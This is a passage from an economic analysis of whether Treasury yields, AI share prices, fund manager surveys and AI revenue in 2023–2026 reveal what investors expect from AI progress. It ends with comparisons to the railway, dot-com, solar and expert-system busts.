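| All 30 | 3.9% | 13.2% | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| 17 "faster" | 0.7% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| 13 "slower" | 97.6% | 74.4% | 100% | 100% |

The "shifted dates" columns come from a second test, which keeps the real sequence of releases but moves it earlier or later relative to the yields. The test allows for developers timing their releases in response to each other, but it can't use releases after early July 2025.

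The "faster" group's results are significant at the usual 5% level on both tests in the shorter window, and only on the random-date test in the longer one. Results are normally weaker in longer windows, but the evidence for a lasting effect is still less secure than the evidence for a fall around the release.

A clear result in one group and an unclear one in the other doesn't prove the groups differ, particularly when one has only 13 releases. A better test is whether yields fell more when the Metaculus date moved earlier by more. They did in the shorter window, with rank correlations of 0.50 for ten-year Treasuries and 0.61 for ten-year inflation-linked bonds (1 would be a perfect match). In the longer window the correlations were only 0.15 and 0.22, which chance could easily produce.

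### How sturdy the result is

Andrews and Farboodi checked whether a few unusual weeks could have produced the pattern. For example, Silicon Valley Bank collapsed four days before GPT-4's release, and bank failures tend to push Treasury yields down. The results changed little when the researchers left out any one release. Leaving out two or three never reversed the fall in the "faster" group, but some combinations made it too small to distinguish from chance.

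The fall in yields also remained after controlling for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news. At long maturities, it was still unusual compared with yield changes around Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences, inflation and jobs reports, retail sales figures and Treasury auctions. The "faster" releases lowered yields in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, though these estimates are less certain because each period had few releases. Adding models from Meta and DeepSeek, which brought the total to 44 dates, weakened the result without changing its direction.

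A harder problem is that many of the releases were close together. Sixteen of the 30 dates were in 2025, and windows covering each date and the 15 trading days on either side would total 496 trading days, in a year with about 250. Andrews and Farboodi used a regression to separate the overlapping effects, but it can separate them cleanly only if every release moves yields in the same way.

Nvidia and the S&P 500 showed no systematic response, even when Andrews and Farboodi looked at the "faster" releases separately. This could mean that news about AI affected how much people value future money without changing expected profits much. But share prices are also much noisier than bond yields. If Nvidia typically moves 3% a day, chance would push its average return over 30 separate 61-day windows up or down by about 4 percentage points. The valuation formula in the earlier example implies that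 a fall in the discount rate from 8% to 7.9% would raise a share's price by only 3.4%, so the noise could hide an effect of the expected size.

### Why good news about AI might lower yields

The direction of the result is puzzling because, if the argument about saving is right, news of faster AI progress should raise yields, whether investors hope for growth or fear extinction.

Under the simplest economic model, taken literally, investors lowered their expectations of growth. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that each release would have reduced expected yearly consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or 1.47 points over all 30 releases. If investors had expected 2% growth in 2022, their forecast would have fallen to about 0.5%, which is hard to believe during a boom in AI investment.

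Alternatively, each release might have led investors to think extreme outcomes were less likely, whether extinction or such abundance that money stopped mattering. Their estimate of the yearly probability would have had to fall by 0.098 percentage points per release, or 2.93 points in total. Unless the estimate rose between releases, it would have had to start at 2.93% or more, which amounts to at least a 59% chance over 30 years. The bond market showed no sign of such a belief in 2022.

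Investors becoming less worried about extreme outcomes can explain at most part of the price changes. Ordinary and inflation-linked Treasuries would be equally worthless after extinction, so a change in that risk should move both prices in the same proportion. But long-dated ordinary Treasuries gained value relative to inflation-linked ones, which suggests that investors also expected lower inflation.

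Other explanations drop the assumption that everyone shares in growth equally. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. If AI enriches people who own risky assets, those who rely on wages may expect to become poorer and so buy safe bonds for protection. The extra return investors demand for holding shares also rises in the model, from 6% to over 20%.

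An AI boom could also push interest rates down by leading the rich to save more. In a model by the economist Ricardo Caballero, the boom mostly benefits wealthy households, which save a larger share of what they have. Unlike in Maresca's model, this can happen without anybody expecting to become poorer.

Chow and colleagues had anticipated the objection that AI's gains might go to a small elite. They replied that wealthy people influence asset prices the most, so interest rates should rise if those people save less because they expect to be far richer. The disagreement depends partly on whether rich people who become richer spend the money or save it.

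### Safer government debt

AI might also lower Treasury yields by making the US government more likely to repay its debts in full. Finance professor Hanno Lustig makes this case with Kung and Paron in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Faster growth raises tax revenue almost automatically, but it raises spending by less, because much of that depends on how many people are retired or on what Congress decides. By official estimates, if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year lower for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue but save only $43 billion in mandatory spending such as pensions.

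One estimate is that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly growth would raise the market value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%, and lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points. An extra 0.5 points of growth would hold the debt to about 124% of yearly national output by 2055, rather than the projected 172%.

Kung and Paron cite an average fall of 0.09 percentage points in the ten-year yield over 15 days, across 17 releases in an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study. On that scale, a fall that size would need investors to expect only about 0.013 percentage points more growth a year. Such a small rise is far easier to believe than a large fall in expected growth, and it fits with investors seeing AI as good news.

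The exact numbers are less certain than the general idea. The article estimates in one place that 0.1 points of extra growth would lower yields by 0.7 points, and in another that it would lower them by 1.01 points. The calculation also assumes that Congress would let the extra revenue reduce the debt. In 2001 and 2003 Congress cut taxes instead, and the surpluses of the late 1990s soon disappeared.

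Andrews and Farboodi found little direct support for this explanation. If investors had come to see US debt as safer, the price of insurance against a US government default should have fallen around the releases, and it mostly did not. Companies' borrowing costs fell along with the government's, although AI could have made companies safer too.

### The opposite result for open-weight models

Most models in Andrews and Farboodi's sample are closed, meaning customers can use them only through the developer. In January 2026, Björkegren repeated the analysis with 24 closed models and 23 open-weight ones from developers such as Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Fifteen trading days after release, the 30-year Treasury yield had fallen by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points for closed models and risen by 0.11 to 0.15 points for open-weight ones. The average change across all 47 releases was close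 to zero.

The evidence is stronger for the gap between the two groups, nearly 0.3 points, than for the rise after open-weight releases, which chance could explain in some tests. Inflation-linked yields moved in the same direction, but about half as much, so part of the difference reflected inflation.

This makes it harder to treat yields as a measure of expected progress, because open and closed models use similar technology and Metaculus forecasts shifted by similar amounts around the releases of both. Björkegren also found that yields did not differ consistently with a model's test scores, its distance from the best model, or whether the Metaculus date moved earlier or later. The last result conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's main finding, though the two samples contain different models.

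Investors may care who controls AI as well as how good it is. A closed model might concentrate profits in a few companies whose wealthy owners save most of the gains. An open-weight model might lead thousands of other companies to borrow to buy their own computers, which would push interest rates up. Björkegren raises several such possibilities but can't distinguish among them, and coincidence is still possible with so few releases.

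Björkegren also points out that, added together, the original estimates implied the models released in 2023 and 2024 had lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, when those yields averaged about 4.25%. Including open-weight models removes most of that implausibly large total.

### AI and the natural rate of interest

Central bankers debate the level of the natural rate, the short-term real interest rate that would prevail once temporary shocks to the economy had passed. Most estimates have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, after falling for decades.

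Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, thinks AI will raise the natural rate of interest because companies will want to invest more and households that expect higher wages will save less. He has raised his estimate of the rate a little. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, and Stephen Miran, a former governor, expect AI to expand what the economy can produce and so hold down inflation. They argue this would let the central bank keep interest rates lower without overheating the economy.

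Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, looked for signs of either effect in four daily estimates of the natural rate. These estimates come from the prices of inflation-linked bonds, after removing the extra return that investors demand for locking up their money. Over the three trading days around each of 26 AI release dates (75 days in all, because some windows overlapped), the estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. If AI explains the rise in the natural rate since 2020, investors must have reacted to it on other days.

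Christensen and Rudebusch chose three-day windows because Andrews and Farboodi's much longer ones are likely to pick up unrelated economic news. They argue that investors with money at stake have good reason to react quickly. But short windows could miss leaks before a release, and Andrews and Farboodi found most of the movement in that period. Both methods show yields falling, which makes the direction more credible, but they share most of their release dates and so are not independent. Christensen and Rudebusch also found an error in the shared list of dates. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash on 11 December 2024, seven weeks before the date that Andrews and Farboodi used.

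This is little evidence for either side of the Federal Reserve debate. The fall is the opposite of what Barr's argument predicts, and Christensen and Rudebusch found no support for Warsh's explanation in surveys of expected inflation. They attribute about a fifth of the rise in the natural rate to news about government deficits and none of it to Federal Reserve meetings, and they call the rest a puzzle.

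### Yields in late 2026

Long-term yields have risen substantially since Chow and colleagues first wrote about them. In May 2026, the 30-year Treasury yield reached its highest level since 2007, according to Traders Union's *AI debt boom lifts long-term U.S. Treasury yields*. In mid-November, the ten-year yield was about 5%. If investors expected inflation of 2% to 2.5%, the ten-year real rate was about 2.5% to 3%, up from 1.6% at the end of 2022.

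An increase of about 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points is roughly what the earlier example would predict if investors had gone from ignoring rapid growth to seeing a 20% chance of 10% growth over the next decade. But the rise may not reflect expectations about AI, because it has more ordinary explanations. In March 2026 Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

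Government borrowing can raise bond yields. *America's Risky Debt* (Lustig, 2026) argues that investors no longer pay as much extra for the safety of Treasuries and sell them when they hear bad news about deficits. A 2025 column published by Zawya suggested that long-term real yields had stayed high, even as the Federal Reserve cut its rate, because investors wanted compensation for political uncertainty and possible inflation. It would be easy to mistake a rise in yields for these reasons for optimism about growth.

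War can mislead in the same way. Historical estimates show that real rates jumped during the Napoleonic Wars, and Chow and colleagues suspect that lenders feared governments would default. The war between the United States and Iran could have raised Treasury yields by adding to government borrowing and threatening oil supplies, or lowered them by leading frightened investors to buy safe bonds.

AI companies' borrowing also affects Treasury yields, because the long-term bonds they sell to fund some of their capital spending compete with Treasuries for investors' money. Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) reports that this spending was running at $750 billion to $850 billion a year, which one investor compared to a federal stimulus package. De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026) expect the borrowing needs to be large and persistent in *How AI Debt Financing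 Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates*. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026), however, argues that hyperscalers' bonds compete less directly with Treasuries as investors demand more extra yield to hold them, because the two become less alike.

This borrowing could raise yields even if nobody expected AI to transform the economy, since a company needs the same loan to build a data centre whether it hopes for explosive growth or a modest profit. Yields might fall if the companies stopped building, whether because AI had disappointed them or because local governments had refused permission.

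Even a serious slowdown in AI might barely show in long-term yields. Suppose slower progress led investors to cut their estimated chance of 10% growth over the next 30 years from 20% to 15%. The 30-year real rate in the example would fall from 3.7% to 3.5%, about as much as the average fall Björkegren measured after closed models were released.

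## Investor confidence, spending and revenue in 2026

AI share prices react to news far more strongly than bond yields do. In 2026, AI shares fell sharply in June, slipped in September and slid for much of November, while most direct measures of AI's capability kept rising. News reports mostly attributed these falls to profits, financing and politics, and hardly ever to failures of the AI itself.

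| Date | Fall | Explanation in news reports | Subject of the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | Nasdaq, 4.2% | Broadcom did not raise its long-term forecast of AI revenue | Profit |
| 23 June | Nasdaq 100, 3.3% | A sell-off in South Korea made investors nervous about chip shares | Profit |
| 14 September | Nasdaq, 0.6% | AI executives called for slower development | Policy |
| 30 October | Nasdaq, over 3.5% | AI's enormous cost might never pay off | Profit |
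| 5 November | S&P 500, 4.4% | Voters had backed limits on data centres | Policy and financing |
| 20 November | Nasdaq, 5.28% | An inquiry into Nvidia's accounts, and high interest rates | Financing and one company's troubles |

These explanations may be wrong, because journalists have to name a cause within hours and nobody can check whether prices would have fallen without the news.

### June: growth that disappointed investors

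Broadcom's AI sales were growing very fast in June, but the company left its forecast for later years unchanged, according to Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble*. Investors had hoped for signs that demand was still accelerating. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 large chip companies, fell 10.3% on 5 June, its worst day in more than six years.

Some businesses that use AI, the chip companies' ultimate customers, were questioning its cost. Axios reports that Uber used up its yearly budget for Claude Code in four months and then capped employees' use. An Uber executive saw no clear link between this use and better features for customers. The consultancy Bain surveyed 951 large companies and concluded that the technology worked but had saved them much less than they had projected. Most still planned to spend more on it.

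Amazon shut down an internal ranking of employees by AI use because some had climbed it by giving AI throwaway tasks. Waste like this looks the same as real demand in a chipmaker's sales figures. If a tenth of all AI use were waste, ending it would reduce chip sales without any loss of useful work.

Alphabet led another fall in tech stocks on 22 June. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. tech megacaps slide as SpaceX extends slump, AI expense concerns grow* (2026) attributed the fall to worries about spending, while Axios' *Tech stock slump could be a reality-check moment* (2026) mostly blamed the loss of important AI researchers to competitors. Of all the year's bad news, these departures were the most closely related to AI capability. But the researchers take their skills to their new employers, so Google's loss need not slow progress across the field.

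In the same article, Axios described AI as "moving faster than ever before". It also reported that some computing power had become cheaper to rent, which some people saw as a reason for the fall in AI shares. Mandeep Singh, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, disagreed and said demand for AI computing was at least five times supply. Rents should not fall during a shortage that severe, so one of these claims probably describes only part of the market.

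### September: executives ask for a slowdown

On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed, according to Tiarsmith's *Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft Rise While Nvidia Falls* (2026). Altman added that progress would continue, and no company announced a change of plans.

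On Monday Nvidia fell 3.4% and the memory-chip maker Micron fell 5.3%, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026) reports that ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, fell 6%, and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 13%. The Nasdaq fell 0.6%, which is no more than it falls on an ordinary bad day.

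Investors do seem to have been reacting here to a possible deliberate slowdown in capability. Amodei wanted to slow down because he feared that people could lose control of AI systems or use them for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, so the fall in chip shares was not a sign that the technology was reaching its limits.

Altman also said that weekend that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026. This may also have contributed to SoftBank's fall, because it meant SoftBank would have to wait longer to sell its stake on the open market.

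Choosing the wrong dates can easily exaggerate the reaction. Tiarsmith opens with Nvidia falling 8% and Meta rising 7% "after" the executives' statements, but these figures cover the whole preceding week. Nvidia closed down only 3.4% on the Monday, so most of its loss probably came before Amodei published anything.

### November: votes, loans and Nvidia

The Nasdaq reached a record on 6 October and then began to fall. On 30 October it was falling for a second day because investors doubted that spending on AI would pay off, according to Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks See Sharp Falls As AI Spending Nears $1 Trillion* (2026), which summarizes a BBC report.

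Four days later, American voters backed candidates and ballot measures that sought to limit data centres. As a result, the S&P 500 fell 4.4% on 5 November, according to KIRO 7's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). The technology analyst Dan Ives had expected growth in the industry's capital spending to peak in 2028 or 2029, but now expected it to peak in 2027 (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*). Ives also thought at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned in the United States would never open.

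But Ives expected the big technology companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, so he was forecasting slower growth in spending rather than a fall. By midday on 5 November, AMD and Micron had lost about 14%, while Reuters reported losses of only 2% to 2.5% for Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft. That difference makes sense if investors expected hyperscalers to build less, which would at least save those companies money.

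The smaller companies that rent out AI computing power had a more urgent problem because they depend on borrowing. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record on 5 November. If lenders demand an extra two percentage points of interest, a company refinancing $10 billion of debt must pay another $200 million a year, however good the AI models running on its chips are.

In the week of 16–20 November the Nasdaq lost 10%, its worst week since 2020, and Nvidia lost 23%. In *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, Croucher (2026) interprets the fall as investors' judgment on how companies finance AI and argues that Nvidia's troubles can't explain such a broad decline. If Nvidia made up 8% of the index, its fall accounts for less than two of the ten points, which supports the second claim. But Ives called the selling "panic driven", and the quick rebound the following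 week suggests that at least some of it was.

Alphabet's shares rose 7.35% on 30 November after the investment bank Jefferies ranked its Gemini Neon model among the best, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026). Shares in Anthropic, a competitor, rose 15.86% the same day, so a general recovery probably explains part of Alphabet's gain.

The recovery was still uncertain in early December. The Nasdaq closed at 24,689 on 2 December, with the ten-year Treasury yield at 5.08%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). That close was 5.7% lower than on 14 September, although AI had produced its most celebrated mathematical results in between. On 4 December the Nasdaq fell another 2.3% after a weak jobs report (24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 1.4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Tech Retreat* (2026)).

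### What fund managers told Bank of America

In November, Bank of America's monthly survey of professional investors questioned 169 people who together managed $461 billion. The survey ran from 6 to 12 November, according to Eastmoney's *美银全球基金经理调查：科技股净超配比例现2006年以来最大降幅* (2026). It began the day after the post-election plunge and ended before Nvidia's results, Anthropic's listing and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

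John reports that a net 12% of the managers were "overweight" in technology shares, down from 37% in October. Managers are overweight in technology if it makes up a larger share of their fund than of the index the fund is compared with, and underweight if it makes up a smaller share. The net figure is the percentage of managers who are overweight minus the percentage who are underweight.

A net 37% could mean that 55% of managers were overweight in technology and 18% underweight, and a net 12% could mean 42% and 30%. Neither figure measures how much money the managers had in technology. The survey was small, so the 25-point drop, the largest monthly fall since 2006, could have come from about 42 of the 169 managers moving from overweight to neutral. It could also have come from only about 21 moving from overweight to underweight, because each of those moves lowers the net figure by twice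 as much.

John also reports that 52% of the managers expected a hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, and that a record 38% thought companies were investing too much. Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*, describes the 38% as another net figure. If so, the share who thought so was at least 38% and perhaps much higher, for example 50% if 12% thought companies were investing too little.

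In October, only 30% of respondents had expected a spending cut, according to Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026), and the share who named an AI bubble as the biggest risk to markets has since risen from 23% to 34%. Asked what companies should do with their cash, 42% wanted stronger balance sheets, 33% wanted payouts to shareholders and 16% wanted more investment.

None of the survey questions reported in the press were about what AI can do or how fast it is improving. A manager who expects AI to do most office work by 2030 might still say that companies are overinvesting, because competition will drive profits down. A manager who thinks the models have stopped improving would give the same answer. The survey would need one more question to distinguish between these two views.

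The managers still had an appetite for risk. On balance they remained overweight in technology, and their cash holdings had fallen from 3.9% to 3.6% of assets. Only 3% of them predicted a recession. They still considered owning chip shares the most crowded trade in the market, according to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026).

### Anthropic's listing

A week after the survey closed, investors rushed to buy shares in Anthropic, an AI developer. The shares ended their first day of trading, 19 November, at just over $97, 17% above the offer price of $83. On the same day, worries about AI took the main US indexes to seven-month lows (Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price*). Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but sold 980 million at $83 (Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*).

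Anthropic's offer price is good evidence that investors as a group had not given up on AI. The company has little to sell except access to its models. Oreskovic valued it at $1.5 trillion at the offer price, about 22 times its annualized revenue for the latest quarter. Someone who believed AI had stopped improving would be unlikely to pay so much.

The 17% gain is weaker evidence. Newly listed shares often jump on the first day because companies and their banks set the offer price a little low to make sure all the shares sell. Anthropic also sold only about 5% of its shares, by Oreskovic's valuation. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a lower total valuation at a higher share price, which implies about 7%. With so few shares available, optimists alone may have set the price.

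Some investors may also have sold other technology shares to buy Anthropic's, in which case the listing contributed to the fall in those shares. It can't have been the main cause, because Anthropic raised only $81 billion, while Nasdaq companies lost over $4 trillion in value that week.

The next day, when its own mathematician announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic's shares fell 8.5%, to about 7% above the offer price. A famous proof brings in hardly any revenue by itself, and nearly everything was falling that day, so the drop doesn't show that investors were unimpressed.

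### What the money is buying

Anthropic's revenue is the best argument for optimism about AI's profits. The company took in $4.6 billion in 2025, $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Its third-quarter revenue must therefore have been about $17 billion, more than the previous two quarters combined and about eight times that of the last quarter of 2025.

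It also reported a loss of $104 billion for those nine months. Oreskovic explains that most of the loss came from the accounting treatment of convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. A company may have to record such notes at their current value, which rises with its share price, so investors' growing confidence in the company can appear in its accounts as a loss.

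AI spending is much larger than AI revenue. Croucher cites the European Central Bank (ECB) for forecasts that the biggest US technology companies will have invested about $5.5 trillion by 2030. Most US hyperscalers now have negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more on operations and investments than they take in. Companies usually borrow to cover the difference. The ECB also counts over $4 trillion of AI commitments that don't appear on the companies' balance sheets (Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*).

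Wang and Chen's condition for AI infrastructure to pay for itself implies that companies investing $1 trillion in equipment that lasts five years, at a 10% cost of capital, need $300 billion a year before counting running costs. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue amounts to $68 billion a year, and only part of that goes to data centre owners. Other developers pay them too, and hyperscalers also use the equipment for their own products, but the equipment from a single year of such spending would still need several customers of Anthropic's size.

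If AI revenue doubled twice more, the sum would look much better, so investors have to judge how long extraordinary growth will last. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that current share prices depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations" and that circular financing, in which suppliers fund their own customers, makes real demand hard to measure. According to Croucher, hyperscalers' earnings have roughly kept up with expectations so far.

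Evidence from the companies that use AI is less encouraging for investors. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI, including more than 60% of those in computing and publishing. The Kent Clark Center's *AI and Growth* reports that a different calculation from the Census survey, which gave more weight to large employers, had shown use slipping to 11% of workers late in 2025. AI's test scores still rose over the following year, despite this apparent decline in adoption.

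In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed flat at 37%. This is disappointing, but the size of the effect may still have grown. A company whose profits rose by 1% because of AI in 2025 and by 5% in 2026 would count the same in both years.

In software, some of AI's value is lost between writing code and getting products to users. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%. At the highest figure, programmers did more than twice as much coding for each release (2.8 / 1.3 ≈ 2.15). Downloads did not rise to match either.

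A company that makes coding models can advance rapidly while its customers' sales barely change. One explanation is that programmers still have to decide what to build, review it and get customers to want it. Poor code is also possible but less likely. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company where code changes per developer doubled, and the share of changes that the company later undid did not rise.

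The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3%. The figure is low because most of the money goes on imports. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $70 million on foreign chips, only the other $30 million adds directly to US output. Furman's estimate rises to about 0.6% when it includes the effects of the stock market boom. This higher figure mostly reflects construction and shareholders' spending, and Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

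### Whether investors have noticed a slowdown that tests miss

Falling share prices could be a sign that the abilities customers need are improving more slowly than the abilities that are easy to test. Investors talk to companies that pay for AI, so they might know things that benchmarks don't show. Some of those companies, such as Uber, have struggled to connect heavy use of AI with better products. Models also do worse at ordinary office work than their test scores suggest.

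The main problem with this explanation is that customers paid Anthropic about eight times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as three quarters earlier. Even allowing for employees who waste tokens on throwaway tasks, that would be odd if new models were hardly more useful than old ones. Uber ran out of money for Claude Code because its programmers used so much of it. The company complained about what it got for the price, which it could have done whether progress was rapid or slow.

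The pattern of prices also doesn't fit well with the idea that investors expect AI to stall. In November they bid eagerly for the listed company most focused on developing AI. On the worst days they sold software firms along with chipmakers, although a stall should help the software firms that AI threatens.

The other explanation is that investors accept the progress but doubt it will earn enough. Ted Parkhill, who runs Incline Investment Management, told Reuters on 5 November that AI would undoubtedly transform the world but that this didn't justify the price of every AI share. The fund managers' answers are consistent with this, since their two greatest fears were an AI bubble and a hyperscaler struggling with its debts.

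Progress in AI can itself increase doubts about returns. Vlastelica (2026) wrote in February that share prices reflected two fears that were "increasingly at odds": that AI would ruin whole industries, and that technology companies' investments in it wouldn't pay off. Both could come true if AI becomes good enough to replace other companies' products but competition among developers keeps its price low.

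This second explanation has more support, but nobody has tested it directly. Parkhill is only one manager, and the Bank of America survey results would be much the same even if many other managers privately thought the technology had peaked. Some of the selling was also due to interest rates and the trouble at Nvidia rather than a change of mind about AI.

### How lost confidence could slow AI

Investors can affect AI's prospects even if they misjudge them. When share prices fall, a company has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount of money, and nervous lenders charge higher interest. Companies then buy fewer chips, and developers have less computing power for training models and testing new methods.

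How much this would slow progress depends on how much of that progress comes from extra computing power. Suppose a developer's computing power doubles every year, better methods make each unit three times as productive, and each resulting sixfold gain raises capability by one equal step. If growth in computing power then drops from 100% a year to 40%, the combined gain is 4.2-fold (1.4 × 3), which is worth 80% of a step. Progress would slow by a fifth, even though growth in computing power fell by more than half.

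That is probably too reassuring, because researchers need computing power to discover better methods. If the yearly gain from methods also fell from threefold to twofold, progress would drop to 57% of its former pace. These numbers are invented, and developers don't publish their real ones. But the example shows why experts can agree on a spending forecast and disagree about what it means for AI.

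Delays in building data centres would have a modest effect on total capacity. Suppose US capacity would otherwise grow by 50% in 2028. If companies failed to build any of the 30% of new capacity that UBS considered at risk, the total would grow by 35% and end the year 10% lower, about three months behind where it would otherwise have been. Companies might also make up some of the shortfall by building abroad. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said in November that every hyperscaler was considering this (Oreskovic).

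A loss of investor confidence would hurt some companies more than others. Anthropic could raise as much as $118 billion from its listing, including $26 billion from partners such as Google and Nvidia, so it can keep buying computing power for some time even if its shares fall. CoreWeave and Nebius, by contrast, have to keep borrowing. Nvidia has helped such companies by investing in its own customers and backing their loans, but according to Croucher, it now promises to be "disciplined and selective" about this.

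Developers that rely on rented computing power would then have to choose between serving customers and training new models. Investors who want revenue would push them towards serving customers. A shortage of money could therefore slow development of the next generation of models while sales of the current one continued to grow.

Spending less now might also prevent a worse shortage later. Richard Saperstein, chief investment officer at Treasury Partners, argues that a slowdown in AI spending would "extend the cycle over a longer time period". Suppose a company invests $100 billion, $150 billion and $200 billion in three successive years, then runs into trouble and manages only $50 billion in each of the next two, for a total of $550 billion. If it had started at $100 billion and added $10 billion a year, it would have invested $600 billion over the same five years, and its investment would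 still be growing.

Any effect of November's sell-off on AI capabilities would take time to appear. Most data centres already under construction will open anyway, and developers can keep improving their methods with the chips they have. A cut in orders at the end of 2026 would mainly reduce the computing power available in 2028, so models released in early 2027 will provide little evidence of whether investors' loss of confidence has slowed AI progress.

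## Earlier technologies whose share prices and progress diverged

Share prices of British railway, internet and solar power companies collapsed while their technologies were advancing quickly. In each case, shareholders lost most of their money while the technology became far more widely available to the public.

| Technology | Share prices | The technology over the same years |
|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1845–1850 | Fell by about two thirds | Lines in use grew from about 2,400 to 6,000 miles, and passenger numbers roughly doubled |
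| Internet, 2000–2002 | The Nasdaq fell 78% | Users worldwide grew from about 400 million to over 650 million, and traffic roughly doubled each year |
| Solar panels, 2008–2012 | First Solar, a leading US maker, fell about 96% | Panel prices fell from about $4 to under $1 per watt, and yearly installations grew more than fourfold |

### Falling shares and advancing technology

The best early British railways paid dividends of around 10% a year, so promoters proposed hundreds more, and Parliament approved over 4,000 miles of new line in 1846 alone. The trains also improved, and by 1848 the Great Western's fastest expresses covered the 53 miles from London to Didcot in under an hour. But many of the new lines served smaller towns or competed with existing ones. Suppose a line that cost £1 million earns £80,000 a year, or 8%. If a second £1 million line raises the combined profit to only £100,000,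 investors' average return drops to 5%, even though passengers have twice as much railway.

The way railway companies sold shares made the fall worse. A buyer might pay £2 towards a £20 share and owe the rest, which the company demanded as construction went on. These demands peaked in 1847, during a credit crisis. Many investors had to sell other shares to meet them, so those sales didn't show that they had lost faith in trains.

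Internet shares fell partly because investors had expected impossibly fast growth. In the late 1990s, telecom executives often said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. That had been roughly true in 1995 and 1996, but Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T, found that from 1997 it was only doubling every year. At that rate, traffic grows eightfold in three years, compared with about 2,000-fold if it doubles every 100 days.

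Growth in internet traffic slowed about three years before the crash. Odlyzko published the evidence in 1998, but internet shares soared for two more years. By the time investors sold, traffic growth was fairly steady.

Technical progress also added to the glut of capacity. Engineers learned to send dozens of colours of light down one optical fibre, each carrying its own data, so existing cables could carry far more than their builders had planned. The Next Web's *The AI rally looks like the dot-com bubble. The companies do not* points out that the companies that laid cables in 1999 went bankrupt, although those cables carry today's internet.

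Cisco, which made equipment for directing internet traffic, survived and prospered. But at one point in 2000 its shares cost over 200 times its profits for the previous year (Ren and Reinicke, 2026, *Is the AI boom a bubble waiting to pop?*). If those profits had grown 30% a year for five years, a buyer at that price would still have paid 54 times the fifth year's profits. Cisco's shares did not return to their 2000 peak until December 2025. The price was so high that its fall can be explained without the rise in the discount rate that Pástor and Veronesi's theory describes.

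Solar panel makers had a more direct problem, because their product was getting cheaper. Customers installed roughly 6.5 gigawatts of panels in 2008 and 30 in 2012. The 2008 panels would have cost $26 billion at $4 a watt, and the 2012 panels $24 billion at 80 cents a watt. The industry's sales had hardly changed, although customers were getting more than four times as much solar power. Meanwhile, Chinese factories were expanding rapidly and European governments were cutting subsidies.

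Part of the fall in panel prices came from cheaper silicon rather than better technology. A shortage of purified silicon had made most panels expensive in 2008, and the price of silicon then collapsed. First Solar's panels didn't use silicon, so the company lost much of its cost advantage when the shortage ended. Even so, solar technology was improving, and anyone who judged it by First Solar's shares in 2012 would have concluded the opposite.

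### When the technology disappointed too

AI had its own crash in the late 1980s, and this time the technology also fell short. Companies were selling expert systems, which applied hundreds or thousands of if-then rules taken from human specialists. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to configure customers' orders and reportedly saved tens of millions of dollars a year. Programmers wrote many of these systems in the language Lisp, and companies such as Symbolics built special computers to run it.

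Symbolics' sales peaked at around $100 million a year in the mid-1980s. A competitor, Lisp Machines, went bankrupt in 1987. Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in 1993, by which time its shareholders had lost nearly all their investment.

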